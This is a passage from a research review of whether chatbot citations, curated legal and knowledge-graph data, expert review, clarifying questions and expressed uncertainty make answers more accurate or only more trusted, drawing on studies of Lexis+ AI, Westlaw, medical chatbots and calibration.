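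Links might also give developers a reason to make citations accurate, since anyone can check them. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. All ten of Seo and colleagues' models showed their sources, yet some misrepresented them more than three times as often as others, so showing sources has not been enough to make citations reliable. Users don't put much pressure on developers either. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users told Ipsos they click through to links. Voters on Search Arena favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Pressure is more likely to come from published audits that name the companies.

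Users would catch more errors if links were easier to use. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that every key claim in a research report should link to the specific evidence for it, and that checking should take little effort. Most chatbots fall short of this. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examines 1,517 references in nine systems and concludes that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

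*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a system that splits an answer about scientific papers into claims and links each one to evidence in the papers. People trusted the language model less with this system than with ordinary citations, which suggests that they noticed how patchy the evidence was. But they relied on the model's answers just as much.

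## Do verified data and expert review make answers more trusted and more reliable?

Links let readers check an answer after a model has written it. Developers can also control which data the model draws on or have experts check its work, and they may call either approach "verified". Survey respondents who say they want official sources rarely specify what kind of checking they mean, and each kind guarantees something different.

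| Kind of verification | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Curated document collection | The documents are real and editors chose them | Whether the system finds the right one and the model reads it correctly |
| Structured database | The result matches the stored record | Whether the query fits the question, and whether the record is right |
| Official source | A responsible body published the text | Whether it is complete, current and relevant |
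| Expert review | A qualified person checked something | Whether that was this answer or only the material behind it, and how carefully |
| Published accuracy figure | The system did this well on one test | Whether the user's question resembles the test, and whether this answer is right |

A model can misread a correct document. Michigan's statutes still contain a formula for unemployment benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, asked AI tools how each state calculates benefits. Their own tool quoted the old formula, including its cutoff date, and answered that Michigan uses it.

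The official reference that Afane and colleagues used as an answer key also had gaps. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor take more than six months to compile its tables of state unemployment law, yet Afane and colleagues confirmed 135 cases in which the tables left out a state's provision. California, for example, can waive repayment when someone was overpaid through no fault of their own and recovering the money would be unfair. The tables list only financial hardship as grounds for a waiver there, so a chatbot that copied them would give some Californians the wrong answer.

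### Trust in the source of the data

The LinkQ system answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, LinkQ runs the query on the graph, and the model summarises the results. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) watched 14 data specialists use LinkQ and deliberately included questions it tended to get wrong.

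Participants sceptical of language models trusted LinkQ more because its answers came from the graph. One said, "I know LinkQ's answer isn't coming from its training". The records do come from the graph, but the model writes the query that selects them, and a wrong query retrieves the wrong records. LinkQ told one participant that *Gladiator* had won best picture in 2023. The participant remembered that the film was old, then suggested that its recent sequel might explain the date. When LinkQ wrongly returned no security flaws for Google Chrome, another participant reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

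The researchers had warned participants that LinkQ could be wrong, demonstrated a failure and put caution icons in the display. Half of the participants followed links to confirm answers, while four accepted answers without checking. Li and colleagues mainly blame the diagrams of LinkQ's workings, which participants liked and which made its answers look carefully produced. No participant used a version without the diagrams or one without the graph, so the study can't separate their effects.

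A published accuracy figure can also reassure people. For *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025), Yoo, Stroud and colleagues interviewed 18 heart patients about mock labels for two medical AI systems. The label for a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat showed 84 correct predictions out of 100, from a study of 400,000 people. Many participants said the accuracy figures strengthened their trust, and one said she probably wouldn't trust anything "less than 75 percent accurate".

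The 84% is a positive predictive value, the share of the app's warnings that are correct. Suppose 200 users have the condition and the app gives 100 warnings, 84 of them correct. The app would pass her threshold but miss 116 of the 200. She was also one of four participants who wanted to know about false alarms and missed cases, and the 84% doesn't measure missed cases.

In Yoo and colleagues' study, nine participants said that clearance by the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, raised their trust or that its absence lowered it. Some seemed to stop considering anything else once they saw that a system was cleared. But the cleared and uncleared systems were different devices, neither was a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure trust numerically.

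In two experiments, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 participants the same medical advice, labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor and an AI together (*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*). Participants considered the advice less reliable when the label mentioned AI, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it. For a chatbot developer, though, it is more useful to compare an AI alone with an AI and a doctor together.

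*Label Over Logic?* (2026) includes that kind of comparison for argumentative comments rather than medical advice. Among the 415 people who correctly identified their label, trust averaged 3.34 for comments labelled "Human+AI" and 2.88 for those labelled "AI". The average for "AI+Human" was 2.98, not significantly higher than for "AI". Human involvement may raise trust in AI text, but perhaps only when the human seems to have contributed more than the AI. Neither experiment tested a label for an official source, or one showing that a doctor had reviewed a finished answer.

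### What legal databases did for the answers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both had large, professionally edited databases before they added language models. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions registered publicly in advance. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the place or date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as the idea that a pedestrian can commit theft by blocking the sunlight from solar panels. The researchers ran the questions between March and May 2024 and scored the answers by hand. Another scorer, who had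 not seen the first scores, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claim. For example, an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, would count as hallucinated. The same answer with no citation would count as incomplete, as would a refusal. An answer counted as accurate if it was both correct and properly supported.

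| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | more than 1 in 6 |

Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guides that Thomson Reuters' own lawyers write and edit, but nobody had checked the answers it generated from them. Limiting it to these guides left most of the questions without a complete answer, and about half of the complete answers were hallucinated.

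Many errors involved real documents. Westlaw's tool attributed a rule to a Supreme Court case that had held the opposite, and it presented a company's announcement as a court ruling. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as still in force, citing the state Supreme Court decision that had struck it down. A lawyer who followed that citation would find a real case on the right subject and would have to read it to discover the mistake.

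Answer length may explain part of the gap in hallucination rates between the two main tools. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and one false statement was enough to make a whole answer count as hallucinated.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. A company spokesperson quoted in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate* objected that the product was not intended for this use and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". According to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024), Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to that tool, and it hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

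In a second reply from Thomson Reuters, Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, said the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy and that the study included kinds of questions customers rarely ask. The company's figure and the researchers' could both be right if the questions differed enough. But Dahn didn't give the questions or the scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the company counted a correct answer with an unsuitable citation as accurate. The patient with the 75% threshold would trust this tool only if they went by the company's figure.

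LexisNexis was happier with the results. It used the title of its reply to report that the Stanford study found Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product. It wrote that it had promised hallucination-free linked citations, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues accept that the links lead to real documents, but point out that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer and still be hallucination-free by this definition.

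Dahn also argued that lawyers can quickly spot inaccurate answers by using the references and Westlaw's other tools. Some lawyers will, but *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### A newer test of the same companies' tools

Legal products change quickly, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each published evaluation as a snapshot of particular tools. In the newest independent test, Afane and colleagues asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law, using the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 states. Westlaw's feature answered 58% of the questions correctly, and Lexis+ AI's answered 64%. These results don't show whether the tools have improved since Magesh and colleagues' study, because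 the newer test covers a narrower task.

Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the Labor Department's tables, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. It often confused related laws, such as treating a power to deduct child support from benefits as a power to deduct food stamp debts. Lexis+ AI erred in the opposite direction, finding only 29% of the provisions. In a separate check of 24 Lexis+ AI answers, half changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all of them, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

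The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83% on the full set. It attaches definitions and cross-references to each passage of law before a language model classifies the passage as relevant or not. A standard retrieval system had scored no more than 70% in earlier work. All these systems searched state law, so the differences probably come mostly from how they found and interpreted it.

Correcting for gaps in the official tables raises STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. In a check of three questions, 7 of STARA's 9 apparently false "yes" answers turned out to be right, compared with 5 of Westlaw's 47, so a full correction would probably have helped Westlaw less. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters, which forced the researchers to cut the background they gave with each question. Some of the researchers had also helped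 develop STARA.

### When curated data reduce errors

To measure what curated data contribute, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions with and without the data. Magesh and colleagues came fairly close by asking GPT-4 their questions without search. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time, compared with 33% for Westlaw's tool, which appears to run on GPT-4.

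But Westlaw's tool also left a quarter of its answers incomplete, while GPT-4 had instructions not to hedge. About 44% of the complete answers from Westlaw's tool were hallucinated, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool's responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Products with access to a curated database could therefore give much better answers than GPT-4 or show little improvement.

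In 2025, Li and colleagues found a larger gain when they gave the same 120 questions to LinkQ and to GPT-4 alone. LinkQ did better on all five kinds of question, from 54.2% against GPT-4's 12.5% on questions that combined several conditions to 91.7% against 20.8% on comparisons. The percentages imply 24 questions of each kind, so LinkQ would have answered 93 of the 120 correctly and GPT-4 would have answered 33.

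The test used the same questions for both systems but may not have used the same model, since LinkQ can run on several. It also scored database queries, not answers in ordinary language. A query needs the graph's own arbitrary codes, such as Q102427 for the Academy Award for Best Picture. LinkQ could look these codes up, but GPT-4 apparently had to produce them without a lookup. GPT-4 might therefore have answered some questions correctly in ordinary language even though its queries failed.

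Curated data made less difference when the competing system could search the web. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared three specialised legal products with ChatGPT on 200 research questions supplied by law firms. All four received the same instructions, and lawyers and librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal products scored 6 points higher on source quality, though ChatGPT did better on sources when a question needed the latest information.

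The products ran on different models, so a stronger model could have made up for ChatGPT's weaker sources. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis were also missing from the results. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

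Vals AI also gave the questions to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. The lawyers scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the four products, partly because their shorter answers left out points the graders were looking for. A lawyer who would get a question wrong might also miss the same mistake in a chatbot's answer, although reviewing an answer is a different task from writing one. Expert review would probably help most on the four question types, out of ten, where the lawyers did better than the AI. Vals AI attributes their advantage to a deeper understanding of context, and to judgement in combining sources or the laws of several states.

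## What do clarifying questions do to answers and to the people who read them?

Links, curated data and expert review all concern whether an answer is true, but an answer can also fail because the request left out a detail that the answer depends on. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to look for such requests in several standard sets of test questions. Their title is an example, since the answer depends on which championship and season the person means. Depending on the set, between 16% and more than half of the questions needed more context. Models did significantly worse on these questions, but improved when the researchers added the missing details without changing the correct answers.

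A chatbot that receives an ambiguous request can ask what the person means, or it can pick one interpretation and answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models often pick one and give confidently wrong answers. Checking the cited pages may not expose the mistake, because they may well support the answer to the question as the model interpreted it.

### What patients leave out

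Doctors ask patients about relevant details they might not volunteer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 patients in which the diagnosis a doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot usually decides alone what to mention.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge medical situations with a language model's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two as if they were the patient. Most were given one of three language models to use, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly web searches. Participants chose a course of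 action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers compared those conditions with a list from four other doctors.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
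| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots, with odds of naming a relevant condition about 1.8 times as high.

Missing information probably explains much of the drop between the first two rows. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and 16 began with only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In the other nine, the participant added nothing.

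The drop between the second and third rows is larger, and clarifying questions would do less to reduce it. In these cases the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant left it out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. A model with fuller information might have suggested fewer wrong conditions, which would have made the choice easier, but the experiment didn't compare models that asked questions with models that didn't.

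The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better when given the full scenario. Their users might not, since participants had the whole scenario in writing and still left out details. A real patient knows more about the pain than any scenario could convey, but may have even less idea which details a doctor would want.

*SymptomAI* (2026) found a smaller gap with Google's Gemini. The model's first five suggestions included the correct diagnosis for 91.5% of short, prepared case descriptions, but for only 72.6% of the cases that members of the public described in conversation. The public's cases were different and may have been harder. The public's descriptions weren't too short, since the conversations averaged 748 words and the prepared descriptions 78, but some of the words in the conversations probably didn't help with a diagnosis.

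### How much better the answers get

The largest measured gains come from programming. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) removed details from software tasks and found that models did up to 74% better when they could ask for the missing information than when they couldn't. This seems to be a relative gain, which would take a model from solving, for example, 20 tasks in 100 to solving about 35.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates the gain for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, without giving them any replies. When an agent asked a question about an incomplete task, the researchers replaced its result with the average of three runs in which the same agent had complete instructions from the start:

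$$Y^{\text{clar}}=(1-C)\,Y+C\,F$$

*Y* is the agent's result with incomplete instructions, *C* is 1 if it asked a question and 0 if it didn't, and *F* is its average result with complete instructions. An agent that asked a question and then failed, but succeeded in two of its three runs with complete instructions, would score 0.67 instead of 0. By this estimate, asking raises the success rate by about 15 percentage points when the task's goal is unclear, but has little effect on constraint violations. The method assumes that any question, even a vague one, recovers all the missing information.

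Other tests do supply replies, but from a simulated user. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), an agent that asks a question receives exactly the text the researchers removed from the task. Real users are less helpful, and *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) found that about 17% of their answers to a product search system's questions were wrong.

Bean and colleagues reran their medical experiment with language models as the patients to test how well simulated users stand in for real ones. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than human participants using the same chatbots. The hard scenarios also differed between the two groups. Gains measured with simulated users are therefore likely to be larger than those real users would see.

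*Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024) tested clarifying questions with people who wanted a short document, such as a letter to an old friend or a divorce letter to a cat. The system asked three questions, then showed two versions side by side, one that used the answers and one based on the original request alone. In 71 comparisons, people preferred the version that used their answers 41 times, preferred the other version 25 times, and had no preference 5 times.

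Part of that difference may come from the instructions rather than the questions, because only the first version's instructions told the model to include "creative original insights". People could also tell which version contained their own answers. They could get some of the same benefit by correcting a draft. In the 36 cases where someone revised one or both versions, 13 people then judged the version based on their answers more useful, and 12 judged the other more useful.

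### Health assistants that ask first

Google researchers have built a chatbot, "Wayfinding AI", that asks people about their situation when they ask a health question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how they developed it from Gemini 2.5 Flash over three rounds of interviews with 33 Americans, then compared it with the ordinary Gemini model.

In the first round, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried one version that answered immediately and another that only asked questions for several turns. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. One said the chatbot felt more like a doctor and gave him a little more confidence because it "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer". The questions reassured him before he had seen whether the answer was better, so a clarifying question, like a link, can be a trust cue.

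In the second round, only one person in ten replied directly to the chatbot's questions. Its answers were now longer, with the questions sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Some people hadn't noticed the questions, and another took them for "rhetorical questions to consider", so the researchers put the answer and the questions in separate columns.

In the final comparison, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. They preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goal and how well it tailored its replies to them. Their conversations with it about the cause of a symptom averaged 5.0 turns, compared with 3.3 with the other chatbot. But they had no clear preference for which chatbot to use for a future question, and neither was clearly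 better for ease of use or for helping them achieve their goal.

People liked the questions, though perhaps not enough to switch chatbots. The two systems also had different layouts, which may account for some of the preference. Sayres and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were more accurate, and they cite earlier work in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

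### What people do with the answer afterwards

Answering two sensible questions first may change how someone reads the reply. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is That Clear?* with 180 people recruited online. Each worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as renting a flat in Chicago, planning a night in New York or buying a smart lock. Half received an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences.

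Each decision had three parts, and each part had one fixed requirement and one open preference. For the smart lock, installation had to happen within a week, but participants could choose whether to fit it themselves or pay someone. Each answer had a paragraph on each part. Each participant saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that broke one requirement each. A faulty answer might recommend fitting the lock yourself, as the participant wanted, but with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the fault by comparing the two.

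Participants then either accepted the answer as it was or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted | 39% | 52% |
| Discernment | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Confidence in using the answer unchanged (out of 100) | 61 | 68 |
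| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates, hardly changed. The questions made people more willing to accept both kinds of answer, as extra explanations did in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment.

Whether that leads to more correct decisions depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, where two answers in three were faulty, the share of correct decisions fell from 61% to 57%. If the chatbot were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, that share would rise from 61% to 70%.

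People sometimes have good reason to ask for changes to a correct answer. Without questions, the assistant picked between the options at random, so people often got a plan that met the requirements but wasn't the one they would have chosen. They asked for a different option to suit their taste after 19% of answers, compared with 11% when the assistant had asked questions first. People therefore accepted more answers after questions partly because the plans suited them better.

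The evidence that people also became worse at finding faults is weaker. Those who had answered clarifying questions identified the fault in writing for 30% of faulty answers, compared with 38% in the other group, and they accepted 66% of faulty paragraphs, compared with 57%. Either difference could be due to chance. The evidence that they spent less time reading is stronger, and they read correct answers faster too. They may have read faster because the questions had already introduced them to the options, but familiarity alone doesn't explain why they also felt less need to double-check.

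Vague suspicion did little to stop people in either group from accepting faulty paragraphs. At the end, the researchers explained each fault and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing. Some may have claimed a suspicion in hindsight. But 143 of the 180 also said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI in daily life.

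Of the people who answered clarifying questions, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more, yet their ratings of trust in the assistant were not significantly higher than the other group's. People may be poor judges of what affected them, or trust in a response and trust in an assistant may be different things. The questions did raise people's confidence in using the particular answer they received. They may have come to believe in that answer without changing their opinion of the assistant, and a study that measured only general trust would have missed the change.

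### Faults in the parts that the questions covered

The assistant asked about two of the three parts of each decision, so Zheng and colleagues could compare faults in the parts it asked about with faults in the part it didn't.

| | Accepted the whole faulty answer | Accepted the faulty paragraph | Identified the fault in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 57% | 38% |
| Questions, fault in a part they didn't cover | 43% | 59% | 37% |
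| Questions, fault in a part they covered | 60% | 72% | 23% |

The first two rows are almost the same. Nearly all the extra acceptance of faulty answers came from faults in the parts that the questions had covered. The same people accepted 76% of correct answers. Measured against that rate, their discernment was 16 points for faults in the parts the questions had covered and 33 points for faults elsewhere.

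Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In conversation, people treat a question and a suitable reply as a sign that they understand each other and can move on, so a participant who had discussed the installation may have considered it settled. Or the paragraph may have seemed right because it followed the participant's own choice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because only the paragraphs that the questions covered were designed to follow the participant's choices. Under either explanation, people took evidence that the assistant had understood their preference as evidence that it had also met the requirement.

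This matters because a sensible chatbot asks about the parts of a task that most affect the result. If people then check those parts less, they may miss the most harmful mistakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could run extra checks on whatever it has asked about.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers wrote the requests and prepared the answers in advance, and participants faced no consequences from a bad answer. The questions were also better than many that chatbots ask, since two researchers had picked the best of three candidates for each. All the faults were broken requirements. The researchers left factual errors out of the main study because only one of the 21 people in a pilot found one, while six found a broken requirement. Clarifying questions may affect factual errors differently.

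The most important limit is that two in three answers were faulty whether or not the assistant had asked a question. This let Zheng and colleagues isolate the effect on readers, but it ruled out the main benefit questions are supposed to bring, which is fewer wrong answers. People accepted 39% of faulty answers when the assistant asked no questions and 52% when it did. If those rates held elsewhere, questions would have to prevent a quarter of all faulty answers just to keep the number people accept from rising. For example, people would accept about 8 of 20 faulty answers without questions, and about 8 of 15 with them.

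Clarifying questions could easily prevent that many errors when most errors come from missing information, as may be the case when patients describe their symptoms. They would be much less help with errors like those in the experiment, where the assistant already had the requirement and ignored it.

### Poor questions

Answering clarifying questions takes effort, but people don't seem to mind a few good ones. Only 17% of Zheng and colleagues' participants agreed that answering took extra effort. In Tix's exit survey, 59% disagreed that it was annoying to answer questions after already explaining what they wanted, and 84% were willing to answer them if the results were better. But participants had signed up for these studies and were asked just two or three questions each. Zheng and colleagues cite another recent study in which clarifying questions raised trust and confidence but also demanded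 more mental effort.

Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that high-quality clarifying questions in web search improved both search performance and user satisfaction, while low-quality and even mid-quality ones did harm.

In a second experiment, reported in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues compared good and poor questions by having 89 people search for information on topics such as a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the choices. A poor one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Satisfaction averaged 3.33 out of 5 in searches without questions and 2.97 in searches where one poor question followed another. It was also 3.33 where one good question followed another, although some of those searches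 may have included poor questions as well. Searches that showed only the good questions produced better results and more satisfaction in less time.

After a poor clarifying question, people also scrolled less and spent less time on the results page even when the next question was good, though a good question partly reversed the effect.

A chatbot needs to recognise when a question is worth asking, and models do not yet do this reliably. *Ambig-SWE* found that they struggle to tell complete instructions from incomplete ones. Li, Wu and Meng found that models instructed to ask either did so every time or asked questions too vague to get the missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, one model asked too much in 52% of sessions, while another never asked.

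*LHAW* (2026) used a language model to classify what was wrong with agents' questions on long tasks. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. Sayres and colleagues note that lay people also find such questions harder to answer concisely. In runs where a model asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38%, and Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Asking for too little was more common when the task failed, at 48% of those runs compared with 26% overall.

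More questions don't always lead to better answers, even with a user willing to answer them. In programming tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that irrelevant or unusable material in the user's replies cancelled out whatever the model learned from the extra questions.

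## Which aids help users accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions led people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so discernment hardly changed. To improve discernment, an aid has to widen the gap between the two acceptance rates. A developer can show which answers are more likely to be wrong, for example with a confidence score, or prompt people to check answers they would otherwise accept. Both approaches can work, but they can also make people reject right answers, and people often prefer the displays that help them less.

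### Calibration

If a chatbot is calibrated, nine in ten of the answers it marks "90%" are correct. Suppose three chatbots answer the same 100 questions. Each correctly answers 45 of the 50 easier questions and 30 of the 50 harder ones. They differ only in the confidence scores they show.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on easier questions (90% right) | 75% | 90% | 90% |
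| Score on harder questions (60% right) | 75% | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

To calculate the calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar scores. In each group they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert \text{average score}_m-\text{share right}_m\rvert$$

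Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. Half of C's scores are 20 points too high and the other half are correct, so its error is 10 points. A scores every answer 75% and gets 75% right, so it has no calibration error, but its scores can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. C overstates its accuracy, but its scores separate right and wrong answers as well as B's do.

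*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that models are now fairly good at calibration but still poor at separation. In the studies it reviews, the AUC for factual questions is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so B is at the bottom of the realistic range. A user who accepted only B's 90% answers would accept 45 of the 75 right answers and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, a discernment of 40 points. But this user would make only 65 correct decisions, ten fewer than someone who accepted everything. Checking the 50 doubtful answers instead of rejecting them would make better use of B's scores, since it could catch 20 of the 25 errors. By the paper's estimate, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would have to discard more than half of its right answers.

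### What readers infer from a model's wording

A model has a kind of internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer compared with the alternatives. Chatbots seldom show this number, so readers must guess it from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people guess. The researchers used multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. In the first round, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

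The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions, where the models were right only about half the time. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that was missing from their explanations.

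In the second round, another 179 people read explanations in three tones, which began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence in the answers closely followed the tone. It also rose with length, from answers with only the opening phrase, to short explanations of about 24 to 34 words, to long ones with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. But the long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the answer and opening phrase, a difference that could be due to chance.

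The researchers had assigned the tones without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate what would happen if the two matched, they kept only the cases where they happened to match, such as an unsure tone with low internal confidence. In these cases readers' estimates were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first round. One would expect this if readers follow the wording and the wording reflects a reasonably informative score, and readers don't need to know the subject for it to work. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep paying attention to the wording over months of use.

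Matching the tone to the model's confidence did not make participants' own answers more accurate, even though their estimates improved. After judging the model's answer to an exam question, participants gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

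### "I'm not sure, but"

Warnings may help people more when they can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resource. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, based on answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Half of the answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

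| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt expressed | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 28.8 points |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 38.0 points |

The first-person phrases raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The improvement with impersonal phrases was smaller and could be due to chance. The researchers planned the comparison of overall accuracy in advance, but not the breakdown in the table, so the breakdown is weaker evidence.

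The expressions of doubt probably prompted people to check the answers. They could not have shown which answers were wrong, because the researchers had added them to both right and wrong answers. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the web for 34% of the answers with an expression of doubt and 23% of the others. Even when a wrong answer had no such phrase, they accepted it less often than the control group did (about 56% of the time against 67%), so the phrases may have made them more careful in general.

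Participants may have exaggerated how often they checked sources. They said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but according to the logs, they opened a link for only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading link titles as reading the sources.

Expressions of doubt made people less accurate when the system was right. In the group with impersonal phrases, people gave the right answer to 94.8% of the questions that the system answered correctly without a phrase, but to only 83.1% of those it answered correctly with an expression of doubt. In the first-person group, the drop was about 3 points. First-person doubt also lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, though it barely changed their ratings of the system's trustworthiness. One participant called the system "very non-committal".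 A developer who judged the phrases by whether people wanted to use the product again would probably remove them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

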